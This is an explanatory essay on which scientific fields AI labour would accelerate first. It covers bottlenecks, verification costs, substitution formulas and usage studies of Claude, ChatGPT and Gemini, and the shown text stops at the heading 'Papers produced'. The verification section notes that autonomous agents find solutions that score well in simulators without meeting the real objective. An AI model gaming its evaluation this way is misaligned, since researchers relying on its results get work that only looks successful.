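# Which scientific fields AI labour would speed up first, and the risks that follow

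## What decides how much AI labour can speed up a field?

AI labour is research work that AI systems do in place of human researchers or alongside them, such as reading the literature, proposing hypotheses, writing code, running simulations, analysing data and drafting papers. Many copies of an AI system can run at once, so an organisation with enough computing power could in principle run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. A field's speed-up is its rate of results with AI divided by its rate without AI. This will differ between fields because research needs more than reasoning, and some fields need much more than others. A mathematician needs little besides thought and a way of checking proofs, while a cancer researcher also needs time for cells to grow, approval from an ethics committee and, eventually, patients.

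The order in which fields advance affects safety as well as benefits. Much research is dual-use, meaning people can use it for good or for serious harm. A program that finds software flaws, for example, helps both engineers who fix them and criminals who exploit them. If some fields advance years ahead of others, their dangers may also come early, possibly before the protections that slower fields would need to provide.

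### One research project, step by step

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided biomedical projects into nine tasks and classed only one, carrying out the experiment, as physical. They also collected reports of how much time AI systems save on the other eight.

The group starts with a question, reads what others have found and settles on a hypothesis. AI labour speeds up this step directly. The literature system PaperQA2 wrote Wikipedia-style articles in eight minutes each, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. The group then designs the experiment by choosing cell lines, doses and controls, and AI can also draft many of these designs. Before anyone touches patients' tissue, an ethics committee has to approve the project. Approval takes 50 to 138 days on average, and filling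 in the forms faster does little to shorten the wait.

Adding copies of an AI model does not directly speed up experiments, because a person or robot still has to grow the cells, add the drug and measure what happens. AI can choose a better experiment or steer the machine, but more copies don't make cells divide sooner. AI can speed up analysis much more. One AI agent took five minutes to find which genes differed in activity between samples, while two bioinformatics facilities reported taking 10 to 12 hours for the same type of task. AI can also speed up the part of checking that involves looking for errors in the reasoning, but checking also involves repeating the experiment, ideally in another laboratory, which takes the same physical work.

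Waiting time slows the work again at publication. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review. The last stage is use, when other researchers build on the finding or a company tries to turn it into a treatment, and its pace depends on people changing what they do. Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers. All eight rated the scientific community's capacity to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial.

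The eight researchers attributed 73 per cent of the time in their own past projects to cognitive tasks, but that category includes waiting for committees and journals, so AI could not speed up all of that share of such a project. Seven of the eight also thought a hundredfold acceleration was too optimistic for hypothesis generation, which is pure thinking. The panel was small, and because it answered in 2025 at the latest, its expectations of AI are probably more dated than its knowledge of waiting times.

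A bottleneck is the step that limits the pace of a whole project once the other steps are fast. In an example by Hebenstreit and colleagues, three months of unavoidable biological waiting make up about 8 per cent of a three-year project. Once AI has compressed everything else, the same three months make up about 83 per cent of the time left. Limited instrument time can have a similar effect. In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, DeBardeleben (2026) of Los Alamos National Laboratory imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. AI agents generate 10,000 candidate compositions, simulations cut these to forty, the programme picks six to make, and only two fit the instrument schedule. Generating 100,000 candidates might improve the choice of those two, but the schedule would still have room for only two.

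### Four constraints

Physical tasks, such as experiments, are the most obvious constraint. They need hands, instruments, living material or fieldwork. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses plant breeding as an example. AI can help predict from a crop's genome which varieties should withstand drought, but breeders still have to sow them in several climates and wait one or more growing seasons. More money would let breeders plant more fields, but they would still have to wait for the crops to grow.

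Data can be missing, secret or of the wrong kind. Companies keep private records of failed experiments, and an AI system that reads only public papers may propose the same experiments again, as Tomašev and colleagues point out. Hospital records are plentiful, and they show which patients took a drug and recovered. But doctors chose who received the drug, so the records alone cannot show whether it caused the recovery.

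Regulation covers laws, ethics reviews and permits. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine in the United States. A key meeting on its emergency authorisation took place almost a month after the companies announced their trial results, possibly because the Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. Better analysis of the trial would not have shortened the notice period.

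Tacit skill is know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. An experimenter may notice, for example, that an instrument is behaving oddly or that a specimen is not representative. DeBardeleben holds that this judgement does not separate cleanly from experimenting, so even when a robot operates the apparatus, a laboratory still needs people who understand how it fails. The laboratory and field scientists in *Beyond the Desk* (2026) used AI mainly for desk work and hardly at all for the physical part of their jobs.

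Tacit knowledge of this kind also matters outside the lab. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), a paper on social science, places running regressions among the tasks that need the least tacit knowledge and have the most scope for automation, and finding a new research question among those that need the most and have the least scope. The paper supports this ranking with argument rather than measurement, and its claim that such judgement is "irreducibly human" is a forecast that could prove wrong.

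### The cost of verification

Verification means finding out whether a proposed result is correct. It can involve any of the four constraints, and its difficulty depends on which ones apply. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, so verifying one takes some computing time. AI has also predicted millions of new crystal structures, which take much more work to verify. To confirm one, researchers may have to run demanding quantum-mechanical calculations, then make the material and measure it. A new drug requires a clinical trial, which involves physical experiments, regulation and a limited supply of volunteers.

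*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that a laboratory experiment or high-precision simulation takes far more resources than the prediction it tests, whereas in most applications of machine learning, making a prediction takes more resources than checking it. Using AI only to generate more scientific predictions therefore tends to create a backlog of untested ones. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, treats the validation of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that AI agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

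Capable AI ought to make checking easier too, because checking is itself largely reasoning. DeBardeleben grants this but says the remaining limit is whatever inference cannot supply, such as a measurement that nobody has made or an institution's authority to accept a risk. Simulations can replace some measurements. Tomašev and colleagues want researchers to use them as filters, but warn that many are crude approximations and that autonomous agents are particularly good at finding solutions that score well in a simulator without meeting the real objective. How much AI eases checking is therefore an empirical question in each field. It can remove almost all the difficulty of checking a formal proof, but hardly any of the difficulty of checking a drug for long-term side effects.

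### Amodei's five limits

The marginal return to labour, land or capital is the extra output that one more unit of it brings. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed asking what the marginal return to intelligence is. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and has a commercial interest in the answer, but the framework does not depend on his optimism. The essay assumes AI that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields, runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. It then lists what would still limit such a system.

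- The speed of the outside world: cells and animals develop at a fixed pace, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- The need for data: particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Intrinsic complexity: some systems are chaotic, like three bodies moving under each other's gravity, and even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people and computers do now.
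- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments slow many changes that would work technically, and Amodei counts nuclear power and supersonic flight among the casualties.
- Physical laws: nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy for each bit it erases.

Three of these correspond closely to physical experiments, data and regulation, and physical laws are a stricter version of the limit set by experiments. Intrinsic complexity is a useful addition because it limits what a field can find out, however good its experiments. Tacit skill is not on the list. The AI Amodei describes directs laboratory robots, or directs people as a professor directs graduate students, so the know-how stays with whoever carries out the instructions.

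Amodei adds that the limits loosen with time. AI might develop a way to use cells in a dish for research that now requires live animals, or help reform the clinical trial system. He expects other factors to limit what AI can do at first, but expects AI to help get around many of them later. He thinks AI could increase the number of major biological discoveries per year tenfold. A rating of a field's constraints therefore describes only where the field starts, and some constraints may loosen much faster than others.

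### A century in a decade

The best-known argument for very large overall gains comes from the same paper by MacAskill and Moorhouse, which the research organisation Forethought published in March 2025. They measure AI research effort by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. They estimated in 2025 that the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year and that the stock of chips for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give growth of at least 25-fold a year, an increase of 2,400 per cent. Human research effort was growing by about 4 per cent a year, so they stated that AI effort was growing more than 500 times faster.

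While AI contributes little, this difference barely affects total research effort. Once AI effort matches human effort, the total starts to grow at nearly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought this was likely within two decades and possible well within one. Their model allows for diminishing returns, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out and researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's work. Under these assumptions, a century of progress in ten years would require total effort to rise about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, where training runs stop growing in size and there is no feedback from AI improving AI, total effort rises about ten-million-fold over the decade.

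This simple version treats research as pure thought, as the paper acknowledges. The need for experiments, equipment and manual work would slow progress, and extra reasoning would help less and less without more of them. One reply in the paper is that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and simulation-heavy parts of biology could together supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine and high-energy physics did not advance at all. This defends the headline claim but changes its meaning, because a century of average progress could then bring few new medicines.

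They also expect AI to get far more from each experiment, by using the equivalent of millions of years of human research to design the most informative ones, and they expect strong incentives to build more equipment and robots. To allow for any remaining slowdown, they multiply the effort required by ten, and still find the century more likely than not. The factor of ten is the weak point because it is an assumption. If reasoning is a poor substitute for experiments in some field, no multiple of extra reasoning will make up for the missing ones. How much a field gains when AI does only part of the work depends on how well reasoning can substitute for experiments.

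The claim that AI labour would speed up some fields more than others is better supported than estimates of the total speed-up. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected the largest acceleration in fields that can progress by pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development. By October 2026, DeBardeleben was describing the change as arriving first in mathematics and software. MacAskill and Moorhouse also stress that institutions would not accelerate with the technology. For decision-makers, a tenfold speed-up would feel like living through the last century's inventions while awake for one hour and forty minutes a day.

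### A hypothesis about the order

*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of research automation, ranks fields in a similar order based on how easily researchers can manipulate what they study, how fast and cheap the feedback is, whether they can undo a mistake, and who is responsible for the final claim. It places computing and the formal sciences as the easiest to automate, followed by physics, chemistry and materials, and parts of biology, with clinical medicine well behind.

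The table rates six fields on the four constraints and on how hard results are to verify. "High" means that the constraint would strongly hold a field back even with abundant AI labour. The ratings are judgements, and the row for software security is an inference from what security work shares with other work on code. They suggest a hypothesis that can be tested against each field's record. Fields near the top should speed up first, and progress in fields near the bottom should be limited by something other than a lack of reasoning.

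| Field | Physical experiments | Data | Regulation | Tacit skill | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | None | Low | None | Low | Low if a computer can check the proof |
| AI research | Low, but training runs need scarce chips | Medium | Low | Medium | Low for small tests, high for large training runs |
| Software security | Low | Medium (private code) | Low for research, higher on live systems | Medium | Low: a test attack works or fails |
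| Chemistry and materials | High | Medium | Medium (hazardous substances) | High | Medium to high |
| Biology | High | High | Medium | High | High |
| Clinical medicine | High | High | High | High | Very high: trials in patients |

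## How much does a field gain when AI does only part of the work?

Suppose AI does all the desk work in a chemistry department, such as reading, planning, calculating and writing, while people still do all the bench work. The amount of extra research the department gets for the same money depends on the share of the work that stays human, the price of AI labour, and how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. A standard formula from economics combines these three factors.

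### A fixed mix of desk and bench work

Let p be the share of research spending that pays for work people still have to do, and let c be the cost of AI labour relative to the human labour it replaces. Start with a budget of 1 that used to pay for one unit of research. The human work in that unit still costs p, while the rest used to cost 1 − p and now costs (1 − p)c. If a unit of research needs the two kinds of work in the same proportions as before, it now costs p + (1 − p)c in total. The old budget therefore buys more research by the factor

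gain = 1 / (p + (1 − p)c)

Computer engineers call a very similar rule Amdahl's law. When only part of a program runs faster, the rest limits how fast the whole program can run.

For example, suppose p = 0.4, roughly the share of physical work in chemistry or biology, and c = 6/95, meaning that 6 dollars of AI labour replaces 95 dollars of a researcher's time. (Both values come from a study by Anthropic, described below.) A unit of research then costs 0.4 + 0.6 × 6/95, or about 0.44 of its old price, and the gain is 2.3. A department that employed 100 researchers who spent 40 per cent of their time at the bench could now employ about 91 who work there full time, and spend the other nine salaries on AI. Even free AI would only raise the gain to 2.5, because all 100 researchers would then be at the bench full time.

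### When thinking replaces some experiments

Researchers can change their mix of desk work and bench work as relative costs change. If analysis becomes very cheap, a chemist can simulate a thousand compounds before making one, and may learn more from each compound she makes. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily a field can substitute one kind of work for the other. When desk work gets 1 per cent cheaper relative to bench work, researchers use about s per cent more of it for each unit of bench work, so if s = 0 the mix stays fixed.

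The general formula takes a little algebra. Once desk work costs c, researchers use c^(−s) times as much of it per unit of bench work. Each unit also costs c times what it did, so spending on desk work, relative to bench work, changes by a factor of c × c^(−s), which is c^(1−s). Bench and desk used to share the budget in the ratio p to 1 − p, and now share it in the ratio p to (1 − p)c^(1−s). Write B for the sum p + (1 − p)c^(1−s). The budget then buys H = p/B of bench work and D = (1 − p)c^(−s)/B of desk work, both in units that cost 1 at the old prices. Economists' usual function for a constant elasticity turns these two amounts into research output:

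output = [p^(1/s) H^((s−1)/s) + (1 − p)^(1/s) D^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Putting in H and D reduces the whole expression to

gain = [p + (1 − p)c^(1−s)]^(−1/(1−s))

When s = 0, this reduces to the simpler formula. The exponent is undefined at s = 1, but the gain approaches c^(−(1−p)) as s approaches 1.

The table applies the formula to the same department. It is an illustrative calculation, not a published result.

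| Elasticity (s) | Bench work | Desk work | Gain in research | Gain if AI were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 7.2 times | 3.3 times | 6.25 times |
| 1 | Unchanged | 15.8 times | 5.2 times | No limit |

The last column shows why the elasticity matters. For any s below 1, the term with c in it vanishes as AI becomes free, and the gain approaches p^(−1/(1−s)). With s = 0.5 that ceiling is 6.25, or 2.5 times 2.5. All the money goes to the bench and pays for 2.5 times as many experiments, and unlimited thinking makes each experiment 2.5 times as productive. Choosing a value for s therefore means guessing how much more a field could learn from each experiment if the thinking behind it were free.

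With s = 1, the department runs no more experiments than before but gets 5.2 times as many results. If AI kept getting cheaper, the number of results from the same experiments would grow without limit. That is hard to believe of a field like chemistry, though s = 1 may be a fair approximation over a limited range.

### What scientists use Claude for

Johannes Hermle, Ben Jones, Lukas Althoff and six colleagues estimated gains of this kind across the sciences in *How scientists use Claude*, which Anthropic published on 5 November 2026. They combined records of how scientists use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with a survey and an economic model.

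The records cover 207,049 research sessions on personal plans between 2 August and 30 September 2026. Of these, 128,914 were in Claude's general apps and 78,135 in Claude Code, a tool for programming and data work. According to *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, a language model read each session and attached labels such as "chemistry" or "data cleaning". The researchers analysed only these labels, to keep the content private.

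The labels come from SciNet, a list of research tasks that Althoff built with Cristian Alamos. They modelled it on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. The version in the study divides science into 34 fields, 318 subfields and 7,262 tasks, and lists properties of each task, such as the hours researchers spend on it each year. Language models wrote the task descriptions (Althoff, 2026, *SciNet*), and the developers checked the list against thousands of papers and laboratory protocols.

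The classifier labels fields fairly reliably and single tasks less so. On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, it chose the right field for 83 per cent and the right task for 69 per cent. Excluding transcripts that still contained the label's wording lowered task accuracy to 64 per cent. Park reports that the main correlations changed by at most 0.04 when Anthropic kept only the sessions with confident labels.

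Computer scientists make up 4.3 per cent of the world's researchers but accounted for 32.7 per cent of the Claude Code sessions. Specialists in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 per cent of researchers but accounted for 15.2 per cent of the sessions. Chemists and medical researchers accounted for a smaller share of Claude use than of the world's researchers. Use varied within fields as well as between them, with heavy use in the computational subfields of biology, linguistics and neuroscience.

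The next table compares the share of time researchers spend on four kinds of task with the share of sessions devoted to each. The time shares leave out teaching, reviewing and other duties, which take up 63.4 per cent of researchers' working time by SciNet's estimate.

| Task | Share of research time | Share of Claude sessions | Share of Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
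| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Anthropic also surveyed 528 scientists, most of whom work in the life and health sciences and already actively use AI. They ranked developing ideas and hypotheses as the most important activity for research results, followed by gathering data. These are the two tasks in the table for which scientists use Claude least. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) gives some reasons for the gap. Gathering data often takes physical work. Scientists may prefer to develop ideas themselves or think AI is weak at it, and some brainstorming probably happens in sessions classified under other tasks.

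The choice of tool may matter too. In Claude Science, a specialised product that entered beta in June 2026, ideas and hypotheses made up 8 per cent of sessions, slightly more than their share of research time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in biology and biomedicine, the AI worked with high autonomy in 73.3 per cent of Claude Science sessions, compared with 23.7 per cent of ordinary Claude sessions.

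About 40 per cent of the surveyed scientists expected AI to carry out entire research projects by 2030 and about 64 per cent by 2035, while 16 per cent thought it never would. The respondents had already chosen to use AI, so a broader sample might be more doubtful.

### A ranking of tasks by AI capability

To estimate what AI could do, rather than what scientists now ask of it, Anthropic ranked all 7,262 tasks. A language model compared tasks in pairs and judged which one AI could do better. Anthropic combined these judgments much as chess ratings are calculated, raising a task's score when it won a comparison and lowering it when it lost. Plotting data and running statistical tests ranked near the top, and purifying mixtures and doing field surveys ranked near the bottom.

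Scientists' behaviour fits the ranking. Tasks in the top fifth appeared in Claude sessions about twice as often as their share of research time would predict, and about four times as often in Claude Code. Scientists hardly used either product for the bottom fifth.

*一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the correlations between the ranking and other properties of the tasks. The strongest, at 0.78, was with suitability for reinforcement learning, a training method in which an AI system attempts a task many times and gets a reward when it succeeds. A task suits this method if a computer can check or simulate the outcome and feedback comes quickly. The correlation was 0.69 with purely mental work and −0.57 with physical work.

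This gives some support to the idea that ease of verification determines which fields move first, and that desk work alone is not enough. Art historians and statisticians both work at desks, but only statisticians have many tasks with answers that a computer can check. The correlation of 0.78 is weaker evidence than it looks, because language models both rated the tasks for capability and generated SciNet's ratings of their suitability for reinforcement learning. Part of the correlation may therefore come from assumptions about AI common to such models. The match with actual use is better evidence because scientists chose those tasks themselves.

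### Three scenarios

Anthropic's economic model estimates how much more research the same budget would buy with AI. In the model, an AI agent costs $30 an hour and a researcher costs $95. Saving an hour of human work takes 0.2 hours of AI work, so $6 of AI work replaces $95 of human work. Scientists spend the time they save on the parts of a project where AI helps less.

The first scenario assumes that every scientist makes full use of what AI can already do. The survey rated AI's involvement in a task on a five-step scale from none to full automation. Anthropic took these steps to mean that AI would take over 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the human hours, and assigned them to tasks according to the capability ranking. AI could take over between 27 and 52 per cent of researchers' hours in this scenario, with a median of 38 per cent. In another scenario, AI automates three quarters of all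 non-physical work, and in the most extreme one it automates all such work.

| Field | Current ability, fully adopted | Three quarters of non-physical work automated | All non-physical work automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.02 times | About 7 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Computer science | 1.96 times | About 8 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2 to 3 times | 3 to 4 times |

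With fixed proportions, the formula comes close to Anthropic's own results for current AI ability, which run from 1.35 in the arts to 2.02 in statistics. It gives a gain of 1.95 if AI takes over 52 per cent of the hours at a relative cost of 6/95, and 1.34 if AI takes over 27 per cent. An elasticity of 0.5 would raise these gains to about 2.7 and 1.6, well above Anthropic's results. Fixed proportions may fit better because today's AI often does only part of a task, and the human and AI parts of a single task are hard to substitute for each other.

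The figures for full automation of non-physical work suggest a higher elasticity. In agriculture, biomedicine, chemistry and materials science, physical tasks take 38 to 41 per cent of researchers' hours. With p = 0.4, a gain of 3 to 4 corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.4 and 0.7. This range is inferred from the published results and assumes that Anthropic's model has the same form as the formula above. With fixed proportions, chemistry could not reach a gain of 3, whatever the price of AI labour.

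The figure of 15 to 16 is mostly a price ratio. A field with no physical work has p = 0, and its gain is 95/6, or 15.8, whatever the elasticity. If the cost of AI labour halved, this gain would double, while the gain of a field with p = 0.4 and s = 0.5 would only rise from 3.3 to 3.9. With s = 0.5, a physical share of just 4 per cent would cut the gain from 15.8 to 12.6. 新智元 gives 4 per cent as the physical share in most disciplines, so either the fields at the top have less than that or Anthropic's model gives higher gains than the formula.

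The scenario with three quarters of the work automated fits less well. With s = 0.5 and no physical work, automating 75 per cent of a field gives a gain of 5.2, and a gain of 8 would require automating about 86 per cent. A possible explanation is that three quarters is an average over all of science, and the share is higher in computer science because AI is good at so many of its tasks.

The order of the fields also changes between scenarios. With current AI, chemistry gains slightly more (1.41 times) than the arts (1.35) or anthropology (1.36). Once AI does all non-physical work, the arts gain 15 or 16 times, while chemistry gains 3 to 4. Today's AI is better at a chemist's calculations than at interpreting a painting, but interpretation needs no laboratory. A field can therefore be late to benefit either because AI is still weak at its non-physical work or because much of its work is physical,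 and better models would remove only the first obstacle.

### Weak points

Anthropic presents the results as scenarios that follow from assumptions, not as forecasts. Park cautions that the company was analysing its own product and that language models produced most of the key measures. However, the low figures for laboratory fields do little to promote that product. The data also leave out sessions on institutional plans, so they may poorly represent large laboratories that buy AI centrally.

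The model largely leaves out the cost of equipment and materials, as Radar Digital notes, and this overstates the gain in every field. Suppose that 30 per cent of a chemistry budget pays for instruments and chemicals that AI doesn't make cheaper, and that people at the bench account for 40 per cent of the rest. Then p is 0.58, and with s = 0.5 the gain falls from 3.3 to 2.1. Desk-based fields lose even more in absolute terms. If a tenth of a computer scientist's budget goes on computing for experiments, the gain falls from 15.8 to 9.4. These budget shares are invented, but they show how much the headline figure depends on leaving out such costs.

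The price of AI labour is uncertain too. Six dollars for each hour saved may be reasonable for cleaning a dataset, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that AI work on open problems can need a lot of computing, even in theoretical fields. Funders therefore have to decide what each problem is worth.

More research does not necessarily bring more discoveries, and the quality of ideas plays little part in the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of AI research, covers one part of this problem with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter for researchers duplicating each other's work. The rate of progress grows with research effort raised to the power of this parameter. If it were 0.5, a sixteenfold rise in effort would make progress only four times as fast, and a 3.3-fold rise would make it 1.8 times as fast.

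The model also leaves out calendar time. The physical share counts the hours people work at the bench, not the weeks they wait for cells to grow or for a committee to meet. A laboratory with twice as many people at the bench can run twice as many experiments side by side, which raises its yearly output, but a chain of ten experiments that build on each other takes as long as before. The model also assumes that people whose work AI takes over can move to the bench, but a bioinformatician may not know how to keep a cell culture alive.

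In a trial reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), social scientists randomly assigned to receive Claude Code had started 14 per cent more empirical projects after six months than a control group, but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, and many participants used AI for much less than it could do, so the trial doesn't refute a gain of 1.4 or 2. But it suggests that the gain takes longer to arrive than a model that ignores timing would imply.

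### Bottlenecks in other economic models

The elasticity remains the least certain number here, and economists have studied what might determine it. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and scientific discovery*, modelled research as a search through a huge number of possible designs, such as molecules. Researchers test candidates one after another, and AI improves the order by predicting which are most likely to work.

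Suppose one candidate in 100 works. Testing at random takes about 100 tests per success. If AI can pick candidates of which one in ten works, it takes about ten, which saves about 90 tests. Even if AI predicted perfectly, each success would still need one test. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl concluded that the gains from AI may not appear without heavy investment in testing capacity. Scientists surveyed for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as one would expect where that investment lags.

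The search model also provides a way to estimate a field's elasticity. If unlimited thinking could make each experiment ten times as productive, a field with p = 0.4 would have a ceiling of 2.5 × 10, or 25, and an elasticity of about 0.7. If researchers already choose their experiments nearly as well as anyone could, the elasticity is close to zero and the ceiling is close to 2.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse's hope that AI will design far more informative experiments depends, in effect, on a high elasticity.

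*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models a whole economy in which machines take over one task after another. The tasks are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so the slowest essential tasks hold back growth. As automated tasks get cheap, a growing share of spending goes to the rest. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that live music becomes relatively expensive as factories become more productive. The chemistry department shows a milder form of the effect. With s = 0.5, bench work rises from 40 to 73 per cent of its budget.

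Each of Anthropic's scenarios stops at a given level of automation. Aghion, Jones and Jones instead let automation continue, so the human share keeps shrinking. This can sustain growth even though some task always holds it back. With s = 0.5, cutting the human share from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the ceiling from 6.25 to 25, and cutting it to 0.1 raises the ceiling to 100.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes both effects in its account of AI research: as AI improves, each unit of computing power does more research, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. In a field like chemistry, shrinking the human share would help much more. If the department starts with a gain of 3.3, halving the price of AI labour raises the gain to 3.9, while halving the human share raises it to 6.2. But better models alone would not shrink that share, because the remaining work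 is physical and somebody would have to build robots to do it.

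## What do measurements of scientific work show so far?

Scientists who use AI say it saves them time, and the number of papers is rising fast, but nobody has yet shown that science as a whole is gaining knowledge faster. A researcher can spend a saved hour on a paper that adds nothing new, so a field speeds up only if it gains knowledge faster. Knowledge gained is harder to measure than time saved or papers produced, partly because the value of a result may become clear only years later.

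### Time saved

In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind, the research group MIT FutureTech and several universities published results from three sources. They took about 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's AI model Gemini and kept only those involving scientific work. They listed 2,690 specialised scientific models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold. They surveyed 637 active scientists in the United States and Britain, nearly half of whom said they use AI every day. Scientists mostly use general models for coding, analysis and writing, and specialised ones for predictions and simulations in their own field.

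Scientists who reported a net time saving from AI saved nearly seven hours a week on average, according to THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). They put most of that time back into research. The average for all scientists would be lower, because this figure excludes those who reported no net saving. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* also points out that the researchers recruited through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

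Saving seven hours a week is a modest gain. A scientist who works 45 hours and saves seven does what would otherwise take 52, which makes her own work about 1.16 times as fast. Codreanu told Hall that, among those who save time, 89 per cent spend more than a tenth of it checking what the AI produced, and 46 per cent spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours do not already allow for this, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on checks works about 1.12 times as fast.

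OpenAI's figure looks much larger. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied academic scientists in a programme that gives researchers free access to ChatGPT. All three authors work for OpenAI, Liao as a contractor. The 251 survey respondents estimated that the same work, at the same quality, would take 1.9 times as long without AI. This is an average over eight kinds of research work (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026), which range from 1.35 for research administration to 2.83 for writing research software (智东西, *科学家拿AI干什么？*, 2026).

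If the ratio of 1.9 held for a whole 45-hour week, AI would be saving about 40 hours, nearly six times the saving scientists reported to the Google team. The two results are compatible if AI speeds up only a few tasks by that much, so that they take about eight hours a week instead of 15. But the samples also differ, since OpenAI's respondents had applied for access to ChatGPT and then volunteered for a survey about AI.

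Both figures depend on people guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts such estimates because people, especially AI enthusiasts, are poor judges of their own productivity. A randomised trial avoids this problem, and the trial of Claude Code among social scientists found more new projects but no more papers after six months.

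### What scientists ask for, and how often they follow up

Liao and colleagues also analysed 580,186 scientific messages that 1,819 scientists sent between 20 August and 22 September 2026. The scientists worked in biology, chemistry and materials, computer science, earth and planetary sciences, engineering, mathematics, and physics. To protect their privacy, OpenAI used software to sort the messages by type of work and did not read them, so nobody could check the sorting by hand.

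Reading and learning made up 27.7 per cent of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT, and writing and communication 26.9 per cent. Requests for it to carry out a whole piece of research on its own made up only 0.4 per cent. The study therefore measures how AI assists researchers, and provides little evidence of how fast a field would move if AI systems ran most of its projects.

About 68 per cent of the scientists sent ChatGPT at least three messages to explore or refine research ideas. This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that ideas make up only a few per cent of sessions, because many scientists could each ask about ideas only occasionally. In 23 per cent of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to propose a research question. More often they brought their own question and wanted help with a specific problem (35 per cent) or with improving an idea they already had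 (36 per cent).

To see how closely scientists supervise AI output, Liao and colleagues counted how often the next scientific message in a conversation, sent within seven days, asked for clarification, checking or revision. Scientists followed up in this way on 31.8 per cent of requests on average. The rate was highest for writing, at 38 per cent, and was 34 per cent both for software and for analysing evidence and theory. Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that needed more expertise.

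The follow-up rate doesn't measure how often the output is wrong, because a scientist sends no further message if the code works or if she gives up and writes it herself. But checking takes effort. In the survey, 45.4 per cent of respondents named the time spent checking and correcting output as a difficulty, more than named any other.

### A growing queue of untested ideas

About 44 per cent of the scientists in the Google survey said that their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, and 41 per cent said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of all respondents named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, compared with closer to a third of those in the physical sciences and engineering. Scientists in health and the life sciences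 spent the largest share of their saved time on checking. In those fields, checking a prediction can mean a new experiment in a wet lab, a laboratory that handles chemicals or biological material.

A field can speed up even while its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose a laboratory used to have twelve ideas a year and test ten of them, and now has forty and tests fifteen. It tests 50% more ideas than before, but its backlog grows by 25 a year instead of two. The survey result shows only that the number of ideas is growing faster than the capacity to test them.

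How much the backlog matters depends on how good the ideas are. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine their quality, though he suspects that many are worth considering. In one encouraging case, described by Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two candidates and the company's AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's choices helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. But this is one small comparison, reported by the company that built the agent.

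Asked to pick up to three constraints on their research, 51.8 per cent of OpenAI's respondents chose limited time or staff, 43.8 per cent chose limited funding, and only 25.5 per cent chose difficulty in validating or reproducing results. More AI labour could relieve some of the staff shortage, but not a shortage of people to run experiments.

### Papers produced

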